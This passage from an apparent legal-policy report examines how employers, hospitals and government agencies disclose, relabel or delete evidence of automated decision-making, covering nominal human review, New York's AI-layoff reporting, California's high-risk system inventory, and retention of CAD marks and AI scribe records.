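The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could say that a person had made the decision, SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied a score, and the applicant could not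 enforce Article 22 against either of them.

The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice could therefore base its ruling on how banks used the scores rather than on who was formally responsible for the decision. But the ruling doesn't specify how heavily a bank must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. It would probably apply if loan officers reversed 2% of the software's refusals and probably wouldn't if they reversed 40%, but the law is unsettled for rates in between.

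Courts can also disagree about the same reviewers. When drivers in Europe challenged Uber for deactivating their accounts over alleged fraud, Uber said that its staff had examined each case. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021, but an appeal court rejected it in 2023, finding that the human role was little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the staff had, or that they had spoken to the drivers.

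### Two exemptions in California

Since January 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals to label messages about a patient's clinical information if generative AI wrote them, and to explain how to reach a person. Neither requirement applies if a licensed health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't define a review, so a doctor who glances at the draft before sending it can claim the same exemption as one who corrects every error.

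*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) describes a simulation in which 20 doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts, some of which contained deliberate errors. The doctors sent more than a third of the flawed drafts unedited. In California, a doctor who had read such a draft before sending it could omit the AI label.

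California's privacy regulations, whose rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, define human involvement more carefully. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. To stay outside them, a firm needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An untrained clerk doesn't meet this standard, but a qualified reviewer can still agree with every output out of habit.

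### Colorado's change of trigger

In 2024, Colorado passed an act that would have applied even when a human reviewed the AI's output. Senate Bill 24-205 covered AI that made an important decision, or was a "substantial factor" in one, in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. It would have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact, and let people appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the act and then replaced it, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that it never took effect.

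The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision in most of the same areas. To meet that test, the output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people.

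The 2024 act set a low bar for a "substantial" factor, which only had to assist in making a decision and be capable of altering its outcome. The new law's "non-de minimis" test sounds much lower, but it also requires an actual effect. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, calls the new test more precise.

Both Colorado tests cover far more than New York's rule. If a score counts for 30% of a hiring decision and an interview counts for 35%, the score would fall outside New York's rule but almost certainly inside Colorado's law. Adding a recruiter wouldn't change this as long as the score still affected who got the job.

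The new law imposes lighter duties than the 2024 act would have, so employers have less reason to try to escape it. Besides the notice, records and human review described earlier, a deployer must explain within 30 days how the technology contributed to an adverse decision, and tell the person how to correct wrong data. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

Employers could still try to use human review to avoid the legal definition, because the Colorado General Assembly excluded tools that someone uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information for human review". An employer could have its software write a paragraph about each applicant instead of a score. If the software left out an applicant's best achievement, the recruiter might reject that applicant without ever seeing a score or recommendation. The employer would argue that the software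 had only summarized information, and a regulator would have to show that the summary contained an inference that affected the decision.

Until 2030, the state's attorney general must also usually give firms 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if it can be fixed. An employer that wrongly claims the summary exclusion may be able to avoid a penalty by posting a notice once challenged. This is fair to firms that made an honest mistake, but it also makes relabelling less risky.

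Duties under Colorado's law begin on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then. The Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) describes an August draft that offered both a low and a high threshold for a non-de minimis factor. An interim draft in October included a presumption of material influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to narrow that presumption to match the statute. If firms can rebut the presumption, they would still have to prove that an output hardly mattered, whereas a firm in New York can decide that for itself.

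### Telling real review from nominal review

An employer that responds to any of these laws by having recruiters read every application may be doing what the legislature wanted. The GDPR's rule exists largely to prevent fully automated decisions on important matters affecting people. A firm that adds a competent reviewer has dealt with that concern, so it would be unfair to call this evasion.

This defence is weaker for Local Law 144, because a bias audit is meant to find bias, and a human reviewer may pass on the AI's bias. In a hiring experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people working without AI chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When they worked with an AI that favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. An employer with sincere reviewers could therefore still produce the discrimination that an audit would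 have detected.

Colorado's new law has a useful definition of "meaningful human review", although it applies only after someone challenges a decision. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the result, look at the underlying evidence, understand the software's purpose, limits and main factors, and not "default to the system output". A regulator can check training and authority from documents, but has to watch what reviewers do to know whether they default to the output.

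The time reviewers spend on each case is the easiest thing to check. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A recruiter who approves 2,000 applicants' scores in two hours spends an average of 3.6 seconds on each. A longer time is weaker evidence of how carefully a case was reviewed, since a reviewer can leave a file open and do something else.

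A low override rate can mean either that human review is nominal or that careful reviewers are checking very accurate software. When Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories of support, staff changed its choice in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Staff said they lacked time and feared their supervisors' reaction, which suggests that their review was nominal.

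A high override rate doesn't prove that a human is actually reviewing the decisions. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A careful reviewer corrects 40 of the errors and mistakenly reverses 10 correct decisions. A careless reviewer reverses every twentieth decision without reading it. Both override 5% of decisions, but the careless reviewer corrects only two or three errors.

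A better test of human review is whether reviewers override the software more often when it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) had an unusual chance to examine this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, because a technical fault at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania had displayed some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They were evidently using other information, as a real reviewer should.

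A regulator could create the same test deliberately by adding fictitious applications with planted errors, as Biro and colleagues did with the doctors' drafts. The employer might add a strong applicant whom the software had wrongly scored at 12 and see whether a recruiter overrode the score. The test would catch a reviewer who accepted every score, even one who kept the files open for a long time, but it wouldn't show whether the software was biased.

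## Government forms and inventories that rely on self-reporting

An employer that withholds a bias audit in New York City may fear a discrimination lawsuit. Some other disclosures bring little or no extra liability. New York State asks employers whether automation contributed to a mass layoff, and California asks its agencies which automated systems they use for important decisions. Yet in the first year of each requirement, no employer reported such a layoff and no agency reported such a system.

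### New York's layoff notice

New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires private employers with at least 50 full-time employees in the state to give notice of plant closings and mass layoffs, usually 90 days ahead. A layoff of 25 people counts as a mass layoff if they make up at least a third of the employees at the site.

In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told New York's Department of Labor to collect data on AI through the layoff notices that employers file under the state's WARN Act. Since March 2025, the form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. According to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), an employer answers by ticking a box and then naming the technology.

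In almost a year, New York received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. None of the employers blamed AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among those that filed without selecting automation, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). In May 2026, the National Law Review still found no employer that had selected it. Giella reports the same in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026), published in December, but her phrase "in the year since" does not make clear whether she counted the most recent months.

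Ticking the box creates almost no legal liability for an employer. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) lists a penalty of $500 a day, plus back pay, for employers that fail to file a notice, but no separate penalty for a wrong answer about automation. In the model, W and F would both be close to zero. The governor's original proposal might have created a small liability gap. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, it would have required employers that cited AI to give the affected workers access to training. But Gutstein and Uddin say the updated form adds only a disclosure requirement.

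### A national count of layoffs blamed on AI

Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts US job cuts by the reason given. Giella reports that the firm attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. This count and New York's zero measure different things, so the gap between them does not prove that employers lie on the form.

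Challenger's figure covers the whole country, while New York's form covers only layoffs in the state that are large enough at a single site to require filing. An employer that announces 5,000 cuts may make few of them in New York, or spread them over many small offices. Employers can also cite AI loosely in an announcement, for example when they cut staff to pay for AI projects. Most of the 142,393 cuts came after the period in which the 162 employers filed.

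Even if a fifth of job cuts are blamed on AI, the share of employers blaming it could be smaller. Oracle let go of about 21,000 people worldwide in a year, according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*, and Oracle says in its annual report that deploying AI has reduced its workforce. If a few large companies like this account for most of the cuts blamed on AI, a state could receive hundreds of layoff notices and expect very few to have the AI box ticked.

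By a rough calculation, New York's zero is compatible with honest answers only if automation contributed to layoffs at no more than about one in fifty of the employers that file. That condition is hard to meet, because the question covers every kind of automation, not just AI. If the share were 1% and every employer answered honestly, the chance that none of the 162 would tick the box would be about 20%. The chance falls to about 4% if the share is 2%, and to about 1 in 4,000 if it is 5%.

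### Why no employer ticked the box

The condition may still have held in the first year. The New York Fed surveyed firms in New York and northern New Jersey and found that AI use had risen notably but very few firms had laid anyone off because of it. Some had scaled back hiring instead, which doesn't appear in layoff notices. The employers that filed with the state gave ordinary reasons such as economic circumstances, bankruptcy or the loss of a contract.

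Public statements about AI contradict companies' self-reports less often than they seem to. The New York City Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated* quotes Amazon's chief executive as expecting generative AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce "in the next few years". Amazon could make this forecast sincerely while laying off people in New York for some other reason.

There is better evidence that firms tell different audiences different things. Fortune (2024) reports that the chief executive of the delivery company UPS said new technologies, including AI, had helped make its largest layoffs possible. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers. A New York layoff notice goes to the employees losing their jobs, their union and local officials. An employer could easily want to leave AI out of that notice, but the motive would be the disclosure penalty, not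 liability.

Hiding AI's role also carries some risk. In Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025), employment lawyers said that the Department of Labor often contacts employers that file notices, sometimes to audit them, and could interview the laid-off workers. It is not known whether its staff have asked anyone about automation.

The question's vagueness could explain much of how employers have answered it. The legislature never amended the WARN Act to include the question, so employers may doubt that they have to answer, as the National Law Review points out. Gutstein and Uddin, however, call the box mandatory. The department hasn't clearly defined AI or "robotic process", and employers may also wonder whether automation has to be the only reason for a layoff or just one of several. Before the launch, the state's labour commissioner, Roberta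 Reardon, acknowledged to Bloomberg Law that defining an AI-related layoff would be hard.

Suppose a bank closes a 60-person processing team because business is slow, and can do so partly because software now handles a third of the team's work. Its lawyers can leave the box empty without thinking they are lying. An empty box presents outsiders with the same null-compliance problem as a missing bias audit.

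The most likely explanation for New York's count of zero in the first year is that automation was seldom the obvious main cause of a layoff, and the form made it easy to omit when it was a lesser cause. Some employers may have deliberately concealed AI's role, but the count can be explained without that. If employers nationally keep attributing a fifth of job cuts to AI while New York's count stays at zero, it will be much harder to believe that AI played no part in the layoffs there.

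### Newer layoff rules

Connecticut and California have since put similar questions into statutes. The table's details on Connecticut's rule come from Giella, and those on California's come from Giella and from Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026).

| State | Source of the duty | In force | What employers must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | The Department of Labor's form | March 2025 | Whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed |
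| Connecticut | Public Act 26-15 | October 2026 | Whether the layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change |
| California | Senate Bill 951 | July 2027 | Extra disclosures if AI or other automated technology caused the layoffs |

A statute removes the doubt about whether answering is optional. If that doubt kept New York's count at zero, some employers in Connecticut should soon report a connection with AI. If none do, the doubt probably wasn't the main reason for New York's zero.

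California's wording could produce fewer disclosures than Connecticut's, because an employer can more easily deny that AI caused a layoff than that AI was connected to it. California's duty also applies only if AI is the cause, so an employer that decides it wasn't will file an ordinary notice, and readers won't learn that the employer considered whether AI was the cause.

Littler notes that California left its existing WARN penalties unchanged. Courts may have to decide whether a notice that wrongly omits AI is defective. If it is, the employer could owe those penalties, while a truthful disclosure would still carry no extra legal penalty. In New York, neither omitting AI nor disclosing it seems to cost employers much.

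New York's legislature has passed a broader reporting requirement, the AI Labor Information Act. Publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report each year how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut and how many jobs they had left unfilled because of it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). These reports would capture the slower hiring that layoff notices miss. The bill was still awaiting the governor's decision in early September, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) was published.

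Senator George Borrello, an opponent, asked how a firm would know that AI was responsible. In The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026), he says he isn't sure whether it counts when an employer uses ChatGPT for an advertisement instead of hiring someone. He also objected to the fine of $500 a day for firms that don't submit a report. The fine would produce more reports, but it gives firms no reason to report accurately, because they could avoid it by reporting zero.

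### California's inventory of its own systems

A 2023 California law requires the state's Department of Technology to list every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use or plan to use. The term covers software whose scores, classifications or recommendations "assist or replace" human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, in areas such as education, employment and criminal justice. Because the definition includes software that only assists, adding a human reviewer shouldn't exempt a system.

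The California Department of Technology's first inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), listed no high-risk systems, based on responses from 198 of 204 agencies. The department's second, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (June 2026), lists six in use. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, had questioned the first result, and its reporting helps to establish which of the six the state was already using at the time of the first inventory.

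| System | Agency | What it does | In use when agencies reported zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Scores prisoners' needs and recommends rehabilitation | Yes |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Predicts felony arrests after release | Probably |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends sanctions, and whether to end parole | Unclear |
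| Proctorio | State University | Flags possible cheating in online exams | Unclear |
| Turnitin AI writing detector | State University | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work | Unclear |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development | Scores the fraud risk of unemployment claims | Unclear, but similar tools were in use in 2020 |

COMPAS is the clearest omission. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* notes that the corrections department had used it for at least a decade. The Static Risk Assessment was probably in use too, because CalMatters reported in May 2025 that the department gave most prisoners a score for their risk of reoffending, and the inventory describes this tool as the department's main predictor of risk. Prisoners with the highest score, 5, can't join the state's community reentry programmes, and the department can't change an automated score.

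The second inventory also lists two systems that weren't in use: a tool for checking cannabis packaging, still in development, and a custom chatbot for reviewing job applications. One State University campus began developing the chatbot in spring 2025 and dropped it that October, so the first inventory correctly omitted it.

The department more likely misread the definition or gave the survey little thought than tried to conceal COMPAS, since a published state regulation requires the department to use it. Answering yes also meant more work, because the agency then had to describe the system's data and safeguards. The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters that agencies had to interpret the law themselves and that he knew only what they reported.

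The employment department had a motive for silence. In 2020 it paused benefits for 1.1 million people after Thomson Reuters tools scored their claims for fraud, and about 600,000 of those claims turned out to be legitimate. When CalMatters asked in 2025 whether the algorithm was still running, the department refused to say, arguing that the answer could help criminals. It may also have wanted to avoid more criticism, but neither motive has much to do with liability for reporting the system.

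At least one system known from other evidence to have been in use was missing from California's report, an omission of a kind that can't be identified from New York's form alone. The California case shows that an organisation can leave out a well-known system even when reporting it creates no real liability gap.

### What the follow-up questions added

Officials mostly sent reminders the first time, but the second time they also asked whether an agency had switched on a system's automated features, whom the system affected and in what area of life, and whether staff acted on its output immediately or as part of a longer review. KPBS reports that the technology department credited these questions for the larger number of systems.

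The department's description of its method only partly supports that explanation. The department says officials met with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system, so the meetings could confirm or reverse those reports but couldn't uncover a system at an agency that had reported nothing. More detailed instructions, a chance to submit late additions and press coverage of the first inventory are all plausible reasons for the new reports.

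The questioning clearly did remove systems. Six agencies withdrew seven systems between them, and the technology department agreed each time that they fell outside the definition:

- two traffic research tools at the transportation department
- a cybersecurity monitor at the state's institute for regenerative medicine
- a system at the California Science Center whose automated features were switched off
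- a bill analysis tool at the finance department
- data analysis for case services at the rehabilitation department
- a funding portal at the health care access department.

Most of these withdrawals look right. A tool that studies traffic patterns, for example, doesn't decide anything about a particular driver. But the finance department mostly repeated the definition in its explanation and never described what its tool does. The transportation department wrote that one of its tools didn't "substantially assist" human decisions, although the law says only "assist". The extra word made no difference for a traffic tool, but a corrections department could use it to exclude a risk score that parole agents may override.

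Even a thin explanation is useful, because outsiders can read it and object. Employers that decide they are exempt from New York City's hiring law don't have to publish their reasons. California's agencies did publish reasons, but only for systems they had reported, so they gave none when they originally omitted COMPAS.

Follow-up questions would be most useful if officials sent them to organisations that had reported nothing. A specific question such as "Do you score prisoners' risk of reoffending?" leaves less room for misreading than "Do you use a high-risk system?", and a false answer would be deliberate. But officials need a reason to ask, such as a contract, a regulation or a newspaper article. New York's labour department could start with employers that have attributed layoffs to AI in statements to investors but not in their filings with the department.

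### New York City's agencies

New York City has a similar weakness in overseeing its own use of AI. In 2023, the State Comptroller found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to that oversight. A follow-up audit published on 27 August 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out each of the three earlier recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still relies on agencies to say which AI tools they use, that some risk assessments are voluntary, and that no complete inventory exists.

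The city is setting up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June, but by August the city had budgeted for six positions and announced little else.

In reply to the audit, a city spokesperson said that the annual report published in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That number would rise if agencies adopted more tools or reported more of the tools they already had. In California, the long history of COMPAS shows that at least part of the increase came from better reporting. In New York City, nobody can distinguish new adoption from better reporting without a list of tools compiled from something other than the agencies' own answers.

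## Evidence of AI use that is deleted or never created

Saved outputs, system logs and purchase records can reveal AI use even when a firm's own answers don't. But the firm usually decides which of these records to keep. If a record is more likely to help the other side in a lawsuit than to help the firm, the firm has a reason to delete it or avoid creating it. Either step lowers the detection probability in the model, and deleting files is easy and often lawful. Radiologists have argued about the practice for more than twenty years.

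### Marks on a mammogram

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. It gives a second opinion to the radiologist, who decides whether a marked area needs further tests. Mark Watts, an imaging professional, recalls that in 2002 staff fed the films into a separate machine, which marked them with circles, squares and triangles. Nobody stored the marks. Digital archives later made it possible to keep them permanently, and health care lawyers met with imaging staff to discuss the liability this might create.

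Part of the concern was that most marks are false alarms. Suppose the software wrongly marks two spots on each yearly mammogram, and each mark covers 1% of the breast. After ten years the archive holds 20 marks. If a cancer then appears at a random spot, the chance that at least one old mark covers it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A jury could easily mistake that coincidence for a warning that the radiologist ignored.

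Deleting the marks doesn't remove all the evidence, because anyone with the original image can run the software again. In *Gray v. Fairview General Hospital*, an Ohio case described in AuntMinnie's *CAD marks* (2005), the plaintiffs said that radiologists had overlooked a cancer. A defence expert ran CAD on the film at the time of the trial, and it didn't mark the cancer either. The jury found for the defence, though nobody knows how much the CAD result influenced the verdict.

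In March 2004, an appeals court held that the CAD analysis was not hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that courts usually exclude because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The ruling allowed a new analysis into evidence but didn't decide whether radiologists must keep the marks they saw when they made the diagnosis. The radiologist James Brenner discussed the ruling in a 2006 article written with the defence's lawyer and the expert who had run the software.

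### The argument over saving the marks

Experts disagreed in 2005 about whether practices should keep the software's marks. Matthew Freedman, a radiologist who had testified in malpractice cases, told AuntMinnie that they should. A saved record might show that the software had missed the cancer too, while a missing one could suggest that the radiologist was hiding something. Brenner also favoured keeping the marks, since without them a plaintiff would argue that the radiologist had thrown away evidence.

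Leonard Berlin, another radiologist, thought a jury would assume an error of judgment if CAD had marked the place where a cancer later developed. He advised radiologists to state in their reports that they had used CAD, but saw no obligation to keep the marks after signing the report. Thomas Greeson, a health care lawyer, added that the software could give different results for the same film. A saved printout might show a mark that appeared only once in several runs, and the radiologist would have no way to prove this years later.

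Most customers of R2 Technology, a CAD vendor, followed Berlin's approach. The company's principal engineer believed these customers had discarded more than 8 million CAD interpretations.

The mock-juror figures for a missed cancer lend some support to Berlin's argument. If the software had marked half of the cancers that radiologists missed, saving every result would raise the average share of jurors siding with the patient from about 65% to 71%. Deletion would therefore protect radiologists unless the missing record itself raised that share by about six percentage points. This estimate is rough because the jurors judged cases involving newer AI, and CAD's frequent false alarms might have made its marks less persuasive.

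### A survey of 45 people

Mezrich and Siegel (2013), in *Legal Ramifications of Computer Aided Detection in Mammography*, surveyed CAD users and presented the results at that year's meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. They posted a link to the survey on the Society of Breast Imaging's website and sent it to subscribers of a trade publication. They received 45 responses, but the response rate can't be calculated because it is unclear how many people saw the link.

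Of the respondents, 91.1% always used CAD in screening, but 71.1% rarely or never archived its output and 24.4% routinely did. 82.2% worried that archived marks might bring more lawsuits or greater liability. Ridley (2015), in *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS*, gives nearly the same figures for what appears to be the same survey, but with 47 respondents.

These percentages correspond to 32 people who rarely or never archived the marks and 37 who worried about archiving them, so at least 24 were in both groups. At least three of the 11 who routinely archived the marks must also have been worried. The published totals don't show whether worried radiologists archived less than others, a comparison needed to link the worry to the habit. People interested in CAD's legal risks may also have been more likely to answer.

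Radiologists also had innocent reasons for not keeping the marks. Early equipment didn't store them, and about half of the respondents rarely or never relied on CAD for an accurate diagnosis. A radiologist who finds the marks unhelpful has little reason to save them.

These radiologists billed for CAD, at about $12 per study in many places, so there was a record that they had used AI. They discarded the software's findings, which matter more than the billing record in a lawsuit over a missed cancer. No clear rule required them to keep the findings, so this was not concealment in the sense used here.

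Berlin defended the practice again in 2015, comparing a CAD mark to an informal chat with a colleague, which nobody has to record. Mezrich and Siegel replied that radiologists don't bill patients for informal chats. Their argument seems stronger, at least for marks that the radiologist looked at before deciding.

### How saving a result affects the decision

Keeping the software's findings can also harm patients, if it makes radiologists reluctant to disagree with them. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. The radiologists had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, they saw results they believed came from real AI systems, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong.

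In eight cases the supposed AI wrongly reported an abnormality. Without AI, radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan in 51.4% of these cases. The figure rose to 80.5% when they believed the AI result would be deleted, and to 86.0% when they believed it would stay in the patient's file.

The difference between deleting and keeping the result was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the analysis included only five radiologists with eight cases each, so the difference amounts to about two readings out of 40. The radiologists also knew they were in a study and couldn't be sued. Real liability might make the effect larger, so a hospital could have a medical as well as a legal reason to delete AI results. But most of the extra scans came from seeing a wrong AI result at all, and deleting the result afterwards wouldn't prevent those.

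### What hospitals keep now

Many radiologists now use newer AI for the same task. About 47% of 215 Society of Breast Imaging members had implemented AI to detect breast cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*. It is harder to find out how many save the results.

Professional guidance favours saving the AI's findings. A 2026 draft from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, proposes that AI platforms send their findings to the hospital's image archive and reporting system, and delete only their own temporary copies of the images. *The Role of DICOM in Artificial Intelligence for Skin Disease* cites a similar recommendation by European and North American radiology societies, which wanted hospitals to be able to investigate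 errors and notice if an AI system got worse.

*Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on archived images, which suggests that others don't. The College's 2025 guidance, *Application of the Records management code of practice to radiology record retention*, sets a minimum retention period of ten years for screening mammograms but doesn't mention AI results.

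Deletion seems much more common for AI scribes, which record a medical visit and draft the doctor's notes. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, states that most American institutions delete the transcript once the doctor has finalised the note. They mainly worry that patients' lawyers could demand it in a malpractice case. Hospitals don't publish these policies, so the claim rests on conversations among colleagues and in professional networks.

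The malpractice insurer COPIC suggests in *Virtual Scribing* that practices erase recordings at short intervals to ease patients' fears about how a practice uses their information. A lawyer at Epstein Becker Green warns that keeping too much AI material creates its own risk in litigation. His colleague recommends storing system logs and confidence scores apart from the medical record. Separate storage could keep the notes readable and preserve the evidence, but a patient who requests only her medical record might never learn that the logs exist.

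AI scribes show how a liability gap can arise without any rule about AI. A doctor who types her own notes leaves one document. According to Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026), a single AI transcription can leave audio, a transcript, summaries, draft notes and system logs. Malpractice law may treat a doctor who uses a scribe the same as one who doesn't, but her patient has far more evidence to use against her. These records can also reduce the doctor's liability, for example if the transcript proves that she gave a warning the patient has forgotten.

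An early court ruling lets American clinics withhold some of this material. In *Raphael v. Mantei*, a patient in Washington State asked for the AI scribe's recording of a video appointment in which her doctor had stopped treating her. In August 2026, a trial judge found that the recording served an "administrative purpose" and was therefore exempt from the state's medical records access law. Henry reports the ruling in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* for the American Medical Association, which supported the clinic and also argued that such recordings should be protected from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other. The ruling concerned a request under the records law, so another court could still order a clinic to hand over a recording in a malpractice case.

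### Why owners may not test for lead paint

A firm can also avoid a bad test result by never running the test. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Lead-Based Paint Disclosure Rule (Section 1018 of Title X)* explains that sellers and landlords of most housing built before 1978 must disclose what they know about lead paint, which can poison children, and hand over any available test reports. An owner who has never tested for lead may truthfully have nothing to disclose.

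Suppose 60% of old houses in a town contain lead paint, and buyers pay $10,000 less for a house known to have it. If buyers expect the average risk, they pay $6,000 less for an untested house, so on average testing costs the owner only the fee. But people often infer too little from silence. If buyers pay only $2,000 less for an untested house, testing costs the owner an average of $4,000 plus the fee.

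The rule partly offsets this incentive. According to EPA's *Lead-Based Paint Disclosure Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), it exempts housing that has been tested and found free of lead paint, so owners who expect a good result have a reason to test. Buyers also get ten days to do their own testing. Owners who fail to provide the required notices and information are liable for triple damages, which makes it risky to hide a bad result but doesn't punish owners for not testing.

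Courts can make it harder for owners to avoid liability through ignorance by asking what they should have known. In a 2008 Ohio case described by The Habitat Group, an owner knew that older housing generally contained lead paint and that the paint in one home was chipping. The court held that the two facts together created a duty to inquire.

It is unclear whether the rule reduces testing. A low testing rate alone wouldn't show that it does, because tests cost money and many owners might skip them even without the rule. A better study would compare testing rates before and after the rule took effect, or between owners about to sell and owners who plan to stay. A legislature could instead require tests, but NAR (2024), the US real estate agents' association, opposes mandatory testing tied to a sale.

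The employer in the running example faces a similar choice about whether to test its hiring software for bias. If it tests and finds a problem, an applicant's lawyer may later obtain the report. New York City's audit law is meant to stop employers from choosing not to know, but an employer that considers itself exempt can still skip the test. Without testing, though, the employer can't find and fix a bias, and it may face a larger lawsuit later.

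### Records that firms keep secret

A firm that has created and kept its records can still refuse to show them. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that this creates a conflict of interest. They treat firms and agencies that make important decisions about people as agents that act on the public's behalf but have different interests, and whose conduct the public can't easily see. Disclosure can expose such a firm to lawsuits and criticism, while much of the benefit goes to other people, so the firm has reason to exaggerate the harm disclosure would do.

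Cofone and Strandburg answer the common objection that people would game a scoring system if they knew how it worked. They argue that gaming requires an imperfect score and a disclosed factor that people can easily change to raise their score without becoming more deserving. An applicant can't change her age, for example, and learning a skill the job needs isn't gaming because it makes her more qualified.

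This test casts doubt on the California employment department's refusal to say whether its fraud algorithm was still running. Criminals would not have learned which details of a claim to change if the department had confirmed that it was. Saying that it had stopped might have encouraged them slightly, but that is a much weaker reason for secrecy than the one the department gave.

Firms also invoke trade secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg accept this argument where competitors could copy an expensive system before its developer had recovered the cost. The argument is weaker when a government has already paid for a custom system. A firm might also choose software that nobody can interpret when a simpler model would work almost as well, and then blame the technology for the lack of an explanation.

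Under the article's proposed remedy, the law would presume that a firm must disclose more about its system if error rates differ greatly between groups or one kind of error is far more common than another, unless the firm could justify the pattern. The firm could disclose sensitive details to a regulator instead of the public. The article doesn't measure how often firms use secrecy in bad faith. The remedy also needs data on errors that a firm might choose not to collect, so it would work best alongside a duty to keep records.

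### American penalties for destroying evidence

Spoliation means destroying or failing to preserve evidence that a party had a duty to keep. In American federal courts, the duty usually begins when a lawsuit starts or the party can reasonably foresee one. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can order measures to repair the harm if a party loses electronic evidence by failing to take reasonable care and the evidence cannot be replaced. To tell jurors to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to that party, the judge must find that the party meant to deprive the other side of it. State courts, which hear most malpractice cases, have their own rules, and some are stricter.

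A hospital that deletes every AI transcript after a week usually does so before it can foresee a particular lawsuit, and it can point to its fixed schedule as an innocent explanation. A doctor who deletes a single transcript after a patient complains has neither defence. The law therefore deters selective deletion far more than routine deletion, even when both have the same purpose.

A duty to preserve evidence also doesn't cover records that were never created. A legislature that wants those records has to require firms to create them, as Colorado does with its three-year record duty. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 or later.

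### The new European product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive puts defendants who withhold evidence at a disadvantage. Under a correction the EU published in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law. By June, ten had published drafts and only Hungary had finished, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

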